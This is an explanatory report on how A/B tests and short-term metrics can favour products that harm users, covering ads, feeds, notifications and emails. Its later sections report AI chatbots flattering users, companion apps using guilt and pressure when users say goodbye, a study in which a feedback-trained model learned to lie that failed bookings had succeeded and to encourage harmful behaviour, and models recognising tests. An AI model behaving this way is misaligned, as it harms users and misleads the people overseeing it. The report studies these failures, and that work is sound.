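*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, meaning how relevant an ad was and how good the page behind it was, determined how their behaviour changed. Google used these results to build a decision metric that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. It had already changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50%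 over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business.

This is a clear case of a company finding that its short tests favoured a worse product and correcting the error. However, the account comes from Google's own ads team and gives no revenue figures. The method also relies on cookies, the small files that identify a browser, so it loses track of anyone who deletes theirs or stops using Google. It measures people's willingness to click on ads, which can fall even if they trust the search results just as much.

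Few teams use the full design, because it needs a large pool of users and changes to the testing system. Sadeghi and colleagues offer a version that works with an ordinary test. It takes the gap between the treatment and control groups late in the test and subtracts the gap at the start. This can detect learning with fewer users, but it can mistake a seasonal effect for learning, for example if the new design works better at Christmas. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments on how members' behaviour changes over time when they see different ads. It describes engagement and revenue as often conflicting.

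### Pandora's 21 months of extra ads

Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran a much longer test from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for almost 35 million listeners. Nine groups of about 1.8 million people each heard a different combination of three, four or six commercial breaks an hour and an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. Another 18 million stayed on the normal schedule. Pandora phased in the changes over six weeks to avoid startling listeners with a sudden jump in ads.

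Pandora could not always find an advertiser to fill a slot, and it changed the schedule only in its mobile app. The groups therefore differed less than planned:

| | Fewest ads | Normal schedule | Most ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads heard per hour | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Hours listened in the final month (normal = 100) | 101.8 | 100 | 97.1 |
| Days active in the final month (normal = 100) | 101.7 | 100 | 97.4 |

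Each additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. Most of the drop came from people listening on fewer days or leaving the service, and only 18% came from shorter listening on the days they used it. A team that measured only how long people listened per visit would have missed most of the drop.

The loss of listening on Pandora kept growing for 12 to 15 months. At first, a 1% increase in ads cut listening by about 0.02%, but by the end it cut listening by 0.07%. The group with the most ads heard 38% more ads per hour than normal. From the early figure, Pandora would have expected that group to listen about 0.8% less, but it listened 2.9% less.

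Even the long-run loss of listening time was small compared with the increase in advertising. With 38% more ads per hour and 2.9% fewer hours, the group heard about 34% more ads in total. This is only a rough guide to revenue, because it ignores whether Pandora could keep selling the additional slots at the same price. But it suggests that the company could have measured the long-run effect correctly and still decided to play more ads. The extra ads also led more people to pay $4.99 a month for the ad-free version, which brought in some subscription revenue.

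*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports similar timings from a later Pandora experiment, which varied the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. Listening took more than a year to settle, while subscriptions settled in less than six months. If Pandora had checked both after half a year, it would have seen the full gain in subscribers but only part of the loss in listening.

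### How often a longer test changes the verdict

The Google and Pandora studies are about a decade old, and companies have since compared many more short and long results. Sigerson and colleagues report that participants in a 2026 workshop largely agreed that reversals are rare, and that published examples exaggerate how common they are because a reversal makes a better story. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find one experiment in which a significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction.

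This is good evidence that most short tests correctly show whether a change helps the business, though two months would have been too short to see most of the loss at Pandora. The exceptions are also important despite being few, because they tend to occur where harm to users is most likely. The exceptions the workshop participants named were changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and some pricing tests.

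Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual filters against low-quality posts. The filters against clickbait and "adsfarm" pages mattered most. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*). A decision based on the first month would have removed filters that made people more active in the long run.

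YouTube saw the same pattern in the other direction when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. In both cases, the better feed reduced engagement at first but increased it later, so a company willing to wait could have improved both quality and engagement.

Longer tests can also strengthen the case for ranking by engagement. When Facebook tested a partly chronological feed in 2018, people spent 3% less time on it after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. Several companies told Cunningham and colleagues that people on such feeds continued to visit less for months or years. Those comparisons were with a complete commercial feed, which usually includes quality filters as well as predictions of engagement, so ranking by engagement may not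 explain the whole difference.

Most companies can't wait a year for every result, so they rely on short-term proxies, called surrogates. The simplest is the early effect on the same metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. For advertising on Pandora, that factor would be about three. The workshop participants generally found this method hard to improve on, and preferred it to complicated predictions that nobody could explain to decision-makers.

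Choosing a surrogate from ordinary usage data is risky. People who click a lot this week are also likely to still be using the service in six months, because they have more free time or like it more. A company could conclude that clicks cause people to stay and then approve clickbait, which raises clicks but drives readers away. In Pandora's data, such methods sometimes got the direction of the effect of ads wrong. Learning a surrogate from past experiments avoids this problem but requires a large collection of long experiments, which few platforms have.

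### Facebook's year with fewer notifications

Notifications are especially likely to look good in a short test. A message saying a friend has posted a photo may bring someone back within minutes, and the test counts that visit. Annoyance at these messages builds up over weeks and may lead the person to ignore later ones or switch off notifications for good.

Facebook ran a test in which some users got only a few notifications, the ones a model predicted people would give top marks in a survey. Those users spent less time on Facebook at first. The company's analysts suspected that happier users would eventually use the app more, so they kept the test going for a year. In a post quoted in the blog entry *Analytics at Meta* (2023), they say that use gradually recovered and ended up higher than in the control group, and that satisfaction rose too. They concluded that a much longer test can give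 a different answer.

The test is the most direct published evidence that reducing an annoyance can eventually raise use, though the quoted passage does not give the size of the gain. An ordinary two-week test would have favoured sending more notifications. Analysts found the gain only because they were willing to accept months of lower use on a hunch.

Other prompts become less effective over time without becoming counterproductive. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, tested "badging", which marks an app's icon to show that something new is waiting. Sigerson and colleagues report that the number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. The short-term result overstated the lasting benefit but was right about its direction.

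Choosing notifications by click rate does not solve the problem. Meta (2022) explains that a model that predicted clicks at Instagram sent many of the daily digests to people who were already very active. Many of them would have seen the same stories without a reminder, so the digests brought few extra visits even though the clicks made them look effective. Instagram therefore looked for active users who would stay as active if it sent them fewer digests.

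Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a newer system that demotes repetitive messages, such as several about the same author. Meta says it significantly reduced the daily number of notifications and raised the click rate. The rate could have risen partly because there were fewer notifications to ignore. If a user clicks on one of ten notifications and Meta drops five that the user ignored, the rate doubles from 10% to 20% with no extra clicks. Fewer interruptions probably help most people, but the click rate doesn't measure how much.

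### How a hundred small losses add up

The Facebook and Pandora tests each examined one kind of change, but a product may change hundreds of times a year. Suppose a social network makes 100 launches, and each raises engagement by 0.1% and lowers users' satisfaction by 0.05%. The effects multiply:

engagement: 1.001¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.105, a rise of about 10.5%

satisfaction: 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951, a fall of about 4.9%

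The company could detect the gains but not the losses. If people use the app for 30 minutes a day with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, as in the worked example of an A/B test, a gain of 0.1% is 0.03 minutes. A test with 28 million people in each group would usually detect that gain, but only the largest services could run one.

If one person in a hundred answers a satisfaction survey, each group supplies 280,000 answers. If the average score is 70 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 25, the standard error of the difference is

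25 × √(2/280,000) ≈ 0.067 points.

A loss of 0.05% is 0.035 points, about half the standard error. The 95% confidence interval would typically run from a loss of 0.17 points to a gain of 0.10. The team would record "no significant effect on satisfaction" and launch the change. It would probably do the same for nearly all of the other 99. A guardrail that blocks only significant losses would stop few of them.

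The combined loss is easy to detect. After 100 launches, satisfaction has fallen from 70 to about 66.6, and a comparison with people who had received none of the changes would need fewer than 1,000 answers in each group. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* explains that large platforms hold some users back from all their experimental changes to measure the cumulative effect. To find this loss, a company would have to ask those users how satisfied they are, as well as count their visits.

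The example shows that gradual harm could escape every test, but not that this usually happens. Some launches make a product faster or more useful, and these may raise satisfaction by as much as others lower it. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking rarely affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. We would expect this result whether small losses were adding up or there were none.

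### When self-interest corrects the error

A company has a commercial reason to reverse a harmful change if the change reduces visits enough. Suppose a design earns 10% more from each visit. The company gains from keeping it unless visits fall by more than about 9%, since 1.10 × 0.91 ≈ 1. Even if the company measures the long-run loss accurately, it will reverse the change only if the loss is larger than that.

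People who had seen bad ads clicked less on later ones, which directly reduced what Google could earn. The loss was apparently large enough for Google to cut its mobile ads. The listeners in Pandora's experiment reacted too weakly to give Pandora the same reason to cut ads, at least by the rough calculation above.

Facebook's users seem to react to ads about as weakly as Pandora's. In a field experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82% of the ads from some of them. Those users spent only 6% more time on the platform, or about 0.07% more for every 1% fewer ads, which is very close to the long-run figure for Pandora. If other annoyances have similarly small effects on use, a platform can add many of them before people use it noticeably less.

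An alternative explanation is that people hardly mind these ads. In a nine-year experiment, Facebook showed no ads in the feed to a random group of users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) offered users payment to deactivate Facebook, and compared how much people with and without ads valued it. Among 53,083 users, they found no significant difference. This is strong evidence against treating every extra ad as a serious harm. But the comparison left out anyone who had already quit Facebook because of its ads, so it may understate how much ads bothered the people originally assigned to see them. Several of the researchers work at Meta.

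Ads can even be useful. Goli and colleagues cite an experiment in which people used a search engine more when its ads were more prominent, perhaps because some ads answered their queries.

How strongly users react also depends on what they would lose by leaving. Someone who gets bad results from Bing can type the same query into Google a few seconds later. Leaving a social network means losing contact with the people who stay, and some users remain on a platform they wish did not exist. If a service has few rivals, its visits may therefore hardly fall as its quality declines. The company's tests would measure this small fall correctly, and its managers would have no commercial reason to act differently.

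### Why coming back is not the same as trusting

Retention, the tendency of users to return, can be a poor measure of trust, though companies often treat it as evidence that people trust a service. A teenager may distrust Instagram but open it every day because friends arrange their weekends there, and a traveller who trusts a hotel-booking site completely may visit it only once a year. Retention is a better guide to trust when people need a service regularly and can easily switch to another.

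Surveys can measure trust more directly, by asking people whether they expect a company to treat them fairly or believe what it tells them. But surveys inside an app also miss the people who have left. Suppose 900 users rate their trust at 75 out of 100 and another 100 rate it at 25, for an average of 70. If the distrustful users leave, the average in the app's survey will rise to 75.

There is little direct experimental evidence on trust. The main results from the long experiments concern behaviour: clicks at Google, hours and active days at Pandora, and return visits at Bing. When Bing's researchers wrote that users "lost confidence", they were interpreting a fall in visits. Facebook's notification test comes closer to measuring trust, because the analysts also reported higher satisfaction, but people can be pleased with fewer notifications without trusting Facebook more.

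A company could fill much of this gap with the holdbacks it already runs. It would ask people on the old and new versions about their trust at the start and again after a year, and email those who had left. If trust fell among people on the new version but they kept coming back, the company would have found a harm that its retention figures could not show. People who left in anger may not answer, so the company would also need to report how many people replied in each group.

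## Engagement and user ratings as targets for AI chatbots

ChatGPT's users can give any answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, so a chatbot company can collect opinions almost as easily as a social network counts clicks. Like engagement, these ratings can be a poor proxy for what people value, because people give them in the moment, when a flattering answer may please them more than a useful one.

### Where users' reactions enter

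Ratings and return visits can influence a chatbot both during training and when the company chooses which version to launch. In one common stage of training, the model writes several replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals is used to score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says these signals include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

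Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the company scores replies as follows:

reward = main score + w × predicted chance of a thumbs-up

| Reply | Main score | Chance of thumbs-up | Reward if w = 0.3 | Reward if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 50% | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 90% | 0.87 | 1.14 |

With these invented numbers, training favours the candid reply at the lower weight and the flattering one at the higher weight, even though the candid reply still has the higher main score.

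Meta has published an unusually full account of how it trained and tested a chatbot model for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company refined the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. Trained annotators picked the more engaging of two replies, and Meta built reward models from their choices. It also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used those predictions to select training examples. Meta then ran seven-day A/B tests of new versions.

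Seven of the eight versions launched from August 2024 raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users did with them. Version 12 was the exception. It scored very well with the reward model but reduced the second measure by 2.9%. Meta concluded that it had trained the model too heavily to maximise an imperfect prediction of engagement, and limited how far a new version's predicted score could exceed the old one's. This limit keeps the prediction reliable, but it does not test whether more engagement is good for users.

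Meta also screened the models for safety. The main response measures Nie and colleagues list include needless refusals and preachy replies, but not flattery or emotional dependence. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, while preachy replies became less common. Users may well have welcomed both changes, but increasing flattery could produce the same figures.

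### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. AI researchers call excessive flattery and agreement "sycophancy".

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first report on the episode, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

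OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before launch, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem, because it relied partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had just added to training. If flattery earns higher ratings, it will raise a model's score in both training and the test.

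OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of its launch evaluations specifically tracked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against its favourable metrics and launched the update because the users who tried it had reacted well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Four employees said that people who tried the version of ChatGPT known internally as HH were more likely to come back daily. The rate of return had by then become an important measure at the company. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH was too eager to keep conversations going.

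OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" as part of its A/B tests in its own reports but does not say that return visits influenced this launch. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT "useful enough to come back to". Bing's researchers tracked sessions per user for a similar reason. But here return visits favoured HH, a version that OpenAI withdrew within days. Ratings also favoured HH, so we can't tell whether the company would have launched it without the rise in visits.

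By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about a day. The public complaints may be consistent with the A/B test, because a change can please the average user while infuriating a minority. If 1% of 500 million users had disliked the update, that would have been five million people.

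The earlier version was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are grave, but they can't show how many of the crises would have happened with a less flattering model or without a chatbot.

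After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider an opt-in trial phase. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

These rules let staff overrule a favourable test, but the commercial pressure remained. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model that some users found cold. That October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's internal messages. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

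### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps offer AI characters as friends or partners. Users often say goodbye to these characters before they leave, which gives the app a chance to persuade them to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond to these goodbyes. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app.

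On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss out on something. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar goodbye on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines results from both experiments.

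| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neediness: "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

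All five manipulative replies kept people talking. De Freitas and colleagues report that the largest increase in messages was 14-fold, but people sent almost none after a neutral reply, so the increase amounted to between three and four extra messages and less than an extra minute and a half.

The increase came from curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Curiosity led people to stay after the hint, while anger led others to send more messages without staying much longer. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, people repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. A measure of engagement would count even a message calling the chatbot "a little creepy" as a success.

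The hint produced the most engagement and did not increase people's intention to stop using the app. A company that used this intention as a guardrail would reject the restraint and the neediness but launch the hint, much as a shop that relies on complaints can miss mild dark patterns. However, the intention was hypothetical, and the experiments cannot show how people would feel after repeated exposure to the same tactic. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than people who need to leave.

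In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people who used AI companions in daily life said the companions constantly asked follow-up questions and encouraged them to come back soon. One said of her companion, "Every time I said something, she had something else to ask me."

It is unclear how these habits arose. Companies may have written them into a character's instructions, or the model may have learned them in training. Selecting for continued conversation could easily produce them. If a company rewards any reply that the user answers within ten minutes, "one more thing" will score well. But the audit covered only the apps' replies, and nobody has shown that A/B tests or engagement training caused these habits.

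### What models learn from users' approval

Researchers can test the effect of training more directly by rewarding a model with feedback from simulated users. An early study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model. In one setting, a user discussed a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for a user who could not see that the booking tool had failed.

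The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour and to lie to users by saying their bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change, because they did not include the users it affected.

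Filtering out harmful conversations before training only partly helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying, but the model began discouraging people from making the trip instead. The users in this study were artificial, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward bad answers. The results show what this kind of training can produce, but they don't measure how often it does so in commercial products.

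Users seldom say that they want flattery. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, examined what happens when a model gets no indication of which users want it. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to improve the mood of simulated users, and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether the writer was at fault.

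Before this training, the model took the writer's side in 34% of cases where readers had found the writer at fault, and in 61% of cases where they had not. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers raised the 34% figure by three or four points. With half the users seeking validation, the model would side with about half of the writers at fault. It also sided more often with writers who were not at fault, and could still distinguish the two groups as well as before.

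Asking for honesty did not measurably protect users. Among writers at fault, undeserved support rose by 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who did not. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model without users who sought validation, undeserved support did not rise. The increase was therefore probably caused by the mix of users, and not by the training method alone.

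When the researchers revealed each user's goal during training, the model behaved more as it had in the 2024 study. It supported at least 96% of the people who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the rest. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may be able to infer such goals. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

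Both studies used small models and simulated people, so the size of the effects may not carry over to ChatGPT. But Zhang and colleagues also tested six usable models that other teams had trained for empathy and released. Five of the six were more likely than the models they were built from to support people who were at fault and had asked for honesty.

### How laboratories measure flattery and dependence

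Companies now publish some results on sycophancy when they release a model. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic than the previous Sonnet model but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring both matters because a company could otherwise eliminate flattery by making its chatbot harsh. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor in evaluations that included users' well-being.

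A test can miss flattery if it measures the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues tried one well-known measure that counted warm replies as validating even when they also told people what they had done wrong, so it showed no increase in validation in their trained models. Their own test worked because it compared people who deserved support with people who did not. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Sonnet 5 appeared largely able to recognise tests, though Anthropic had seen only modest effects on its behaviour.

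*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether those techniques change people's beliefs and decisions. If researchers measured only the outcome, a model that often used such techniques without success would look harmless. The paper expands on tests in the model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and its experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India.

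Dependence is harder to test before launch because it develops over weeks. OpenAI has instead searched samples of real conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. The figure depends on how the company distinguishes enjoying a chatbot from relying on it too much.

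OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab describes this as a correlation, not a proven effect, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. A company could test whether a particular design causes harm by assigning versions at random and tracking users' well-being for months. *Position* (2026) argues that such longer-term outcomes are rarely measured, while ratings from a single session are easy to collect and tend to reward agreement.

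*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a chatbot trained on a different target, a combination of long-term outcomes related to welfare in which retention earns no reward on its own. The researchers would have stopped their A/B test if distress or complaints had risen. They acknowledge that the same method could also be used to optimise for engagement alone.

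### How chatbots differ from feeds

A social network mostly ranks posts that other people have written, while a chatbot company's own model writes the replies. An A/B test of a new feed therefore misses how creators will respond after the launch, but users in a test of a new chatbot get its new replies from the first day. The company can also correct its product faster. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions overnight, whereas Facebook could not rewrite angry posts by political parties.

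Once a company launches a version of a chatbot, people's conversations with it can become training data for the next. Meta works this way, and found that training on prompts from conversations with its latest model raised engagement more than training on older prompts. A seven-day test of one version can't show the effect of repeating this feedback loop ten times.

Companies can also fund chatbots through subscriptions, which can favour a chatbot that solves problems quickly. Suppose each exchange costs the company 1 cent. A user who pays $20 a month and gets the help they need in 200 exchanges leaves the company $18, while one who chats through 1,000 leaves only $10. If the service were free and earned 2 cents in advertising per exchange, the company would make $2 from the first user and $10 from the second after costs.

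Flattery may even discourage some users from conversing with a chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed the flattery and from then on used the chatbot only for practical tasks. Many believed the company had made the chatbot flattering on purpose to keep them engaged.

But a subscriber has to keep renewing, and emotional attachment is one reason to do so. Of the five apps that used manipulative replies when users said goodbye, De Freitas and colleagues name three that carried advertisements. The other two, Replika and Character.ai, used such replies in 31% and 26.5% of cases, more often than Chai, which had ads. Five apps are too few to establish a pattern. But someone who pays for a companion is paying for the conversation itself, so charging a subscription does little to separate usefulness from time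 spent.

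## What separates harmful from benign experimentation

A company can change the metric it uses to judge its tests without changing how it makes money. Amazon did this with its marketing emails, as Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe in their textbook chapter on metrics.

### How Amazon repaired its email metric

Amazon's software ran many email campaigns at once. One might tell customers about a new book by an author they had bought before. Each campaign got credit for whatever people bought after clicking on its emails. Sending more emails could only increase this total, so campaigns sent more and more, and customers began to complain. Amazon first limited how often it could email each person, but it still needed a way to choose which campaigns' emails to send within that limit.

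The company then began to count what it lost when an annoyed customer unsubscribed and it could no longer email that person:

score = (revenue − unsubscribes × lifetime loss per unsubscribe) / recipients

Suppose a campaign goes to 100,000 people, brings in $2,400 and causes 800 of them to unsubscribe, and each unsubscribe costs Amazon $4 in future sales.

old score: 2,400 / 100,000 = +2.4 cents per recipient

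new score: (2,400 − 800 × 4) / 100,000 = −0.8 cents per recipient

The campaign is worth sending only if an unsubscribe costs less than $3. When Amazon put the loss from each unsubscribe at just a few dollars, more than half of its campaigns had negative scores. Amazon also redesigned the unsubscribe page so that people left one family of campaigns by default instead of all its emails, which made each unsubscribe less costly.

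Amazon kept testing and kept its commercial goal, which supports the view that harm comes from a badly chosen metric. But the formula includes only Amazon's losses. It leaves out the irritation of people who delete the emails without unsubscribing, and a team could raise its score by making the unsubscribe link harder to find. The Prime cancellation process allegedly rewarded similar obstacles.

Sending fewer emails is not always better. *Does Customer Email Engagement Improve Profitability?* reports a field experiment at a subscription service in which two emails, sent half a month apart, made customers 7.4% more likely to still be subscribed five months after the experiment began. Customers also used the service 7% more, though there were signs of fatigue after the second email. A team using a good metric would send those two emails but not later ones that only annoyed people.

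### Choosing a metric tied to lasting value

YouTube made a similar fix in 2012, when it switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but Cunningham and colleagues report that retention rose in the long run. Including watch time penalises videos with misleading titles, which people open and quickly abandon, but not videos that people watch to the end and regret.

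Teams can also meet a target in ways that defeat its purpose. In *Online Controlled Experiments*, a set of slides from his time at Microsoft, Kohavi (2016) imagines a manager who learns that 2% of searches return no results and tells a team to reduce the figure. The team can do so by showing irrelevant products. Kohavi himself had searched an Amazon service for brochure paper and got toilet paper. He reports that Bing revised its decision metric every year as its staff learned more. Such revisions also give teams less time to exploit any one version.

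Even a well-chosen metric exaggerates a programme's success, because companies launch the changes that happened to score well. Suppose the true effects of new ideas average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1%, while the random error in each test has a standard deviation of 0.2%. If an idea scores +0.5%, its true effect is on average only

0.5% × 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.1%.

*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) shows that running more tests does not remove this bias. It recommends choosing the winner with one part of the data and measuring its gain with the rest. The bias matters for users because a manager may accept some harm to them in return for an apparent gain of 0.5% when the real gain is 0.1%.

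### Guardrails that can stop a launch

By 2016, Microsoft was checking some guardrails within 15 minutes of starting a test, and its software automatically shut down tests that did serious damage. This works well for crashes and broken pages. Small losses of satisfaction are harder to catch, and whether a guardrail stops them depends on how the company handles uncertain results.

A lenient guardrail blocks a launch only if the test shows a significant loss. A strict one blocks it unless the test rules out a loss larger than an agreed margin. The table applies both rules to the survey in the example of a hundred small launches, with a margin of 0.1 points for the strict rule. The survey had 280,000 answers per group and a standard error of 0.067 points.

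| Measured change in satisfaction | 95% confidence interval | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.035 | −0.17 to +0.10 | Launch | Block |
| 0 | −0.13 to +0.13 | Launch | Block |
| +0.05 | −0.08 to +0.18 | Launch | Launch |

The strict rule stops the small loss that the lenient rule lets through, but it also stops many harmless changes. The company would need about 980,000 answers per group to approve a harmless change 80% of the time. If it had ten independent guardrails that each approved harmless changes at that rate, only about one harmless change in nine would pass them all. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* shows that companies need to give each guardrail test more statistical power when they use several.

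Harm can accumulate even under strict guardrails. A hundred launches that each lowered satisfaction by 0.05 points would lower it by five points in total, and every launch could pass its guardrail if the surveys were large enough. A company therefore also needs a limit on the total loss over a year.

Someone must also have the authority to enforce the guardrail. OpenAI's testers sensed something was wrong with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but the company launched it anyway and only afterwards made such concerns a reason to block a launch. Companies can also use engagement as a guardrail against safety changes. When Facebook demoted posts that users called bad for the world, people opened the app less often, so the company weakened the demotion. Outsiders rarely learn which launches a company has blocked, so the case for binding guardrails rests on episodes like these rather than a comparison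 of many companies.

### Finding harm in a small group

Cunningham and colleagues warn that a 1% average change across all users may really be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Diet videos, for example, may be fine for most people but harm someone with an eating disorder. Microsoft tested a feature that helped most users but froze Internet Explorer 7. Few people used that browser, but the harm to them was large enough to make the average result negative. If the bug had been milder, the average would have stayed positive and the team might have launched the feature.

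To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a test needs about 15.7/d² people in each group. Detecting a harm of 0.1 standard deviations therefore takes about 1,570 people per group if the harm affects everyone. If it affects only 1% of users, and the team knows who they are, the test needs 1,570 of those users per group, or 157,000 users per group in total. A team that looks only at the average would have to detect an effect of 0.001 standard deviations, which takes 15.7 million users per group.

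Teams often don't know which users are vulnerable, and most people would not want a video app to record who has an eating disorder. A company can instead measure how much of a certain kind of content each person sees. Cunningham and colleagues describe a change to YouTube's recommendations that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms. A team can limit these by naming the groups in advance and repeating the test when one appears to be harmed.

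Routine data cleaning can remove the people most at risk. Microsoft's MSN home page tested a rotating panel with 16 slides instead of 12, and the longer panel seemed to reduce engagement. Then staff noticed that the group with 16 slides contained 49.8% of users instead of 50%. Some people had clicked so much more that the software had classified them as bots and removed their data. With those people restored, the longer panel clearly increased engagement.

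Kohavi also advises capping each user's figures at the 99th percentile, so that a library ordering hundreds of books does not distort a sales test. In a test of a more compelling video feed, however, the top 1% may include the people whose use is out of control. If the cap is six hours a day, the results will not show that someone's use has risen from six hours to ten.

### Holdbacks, comprehension checks and people outside the test

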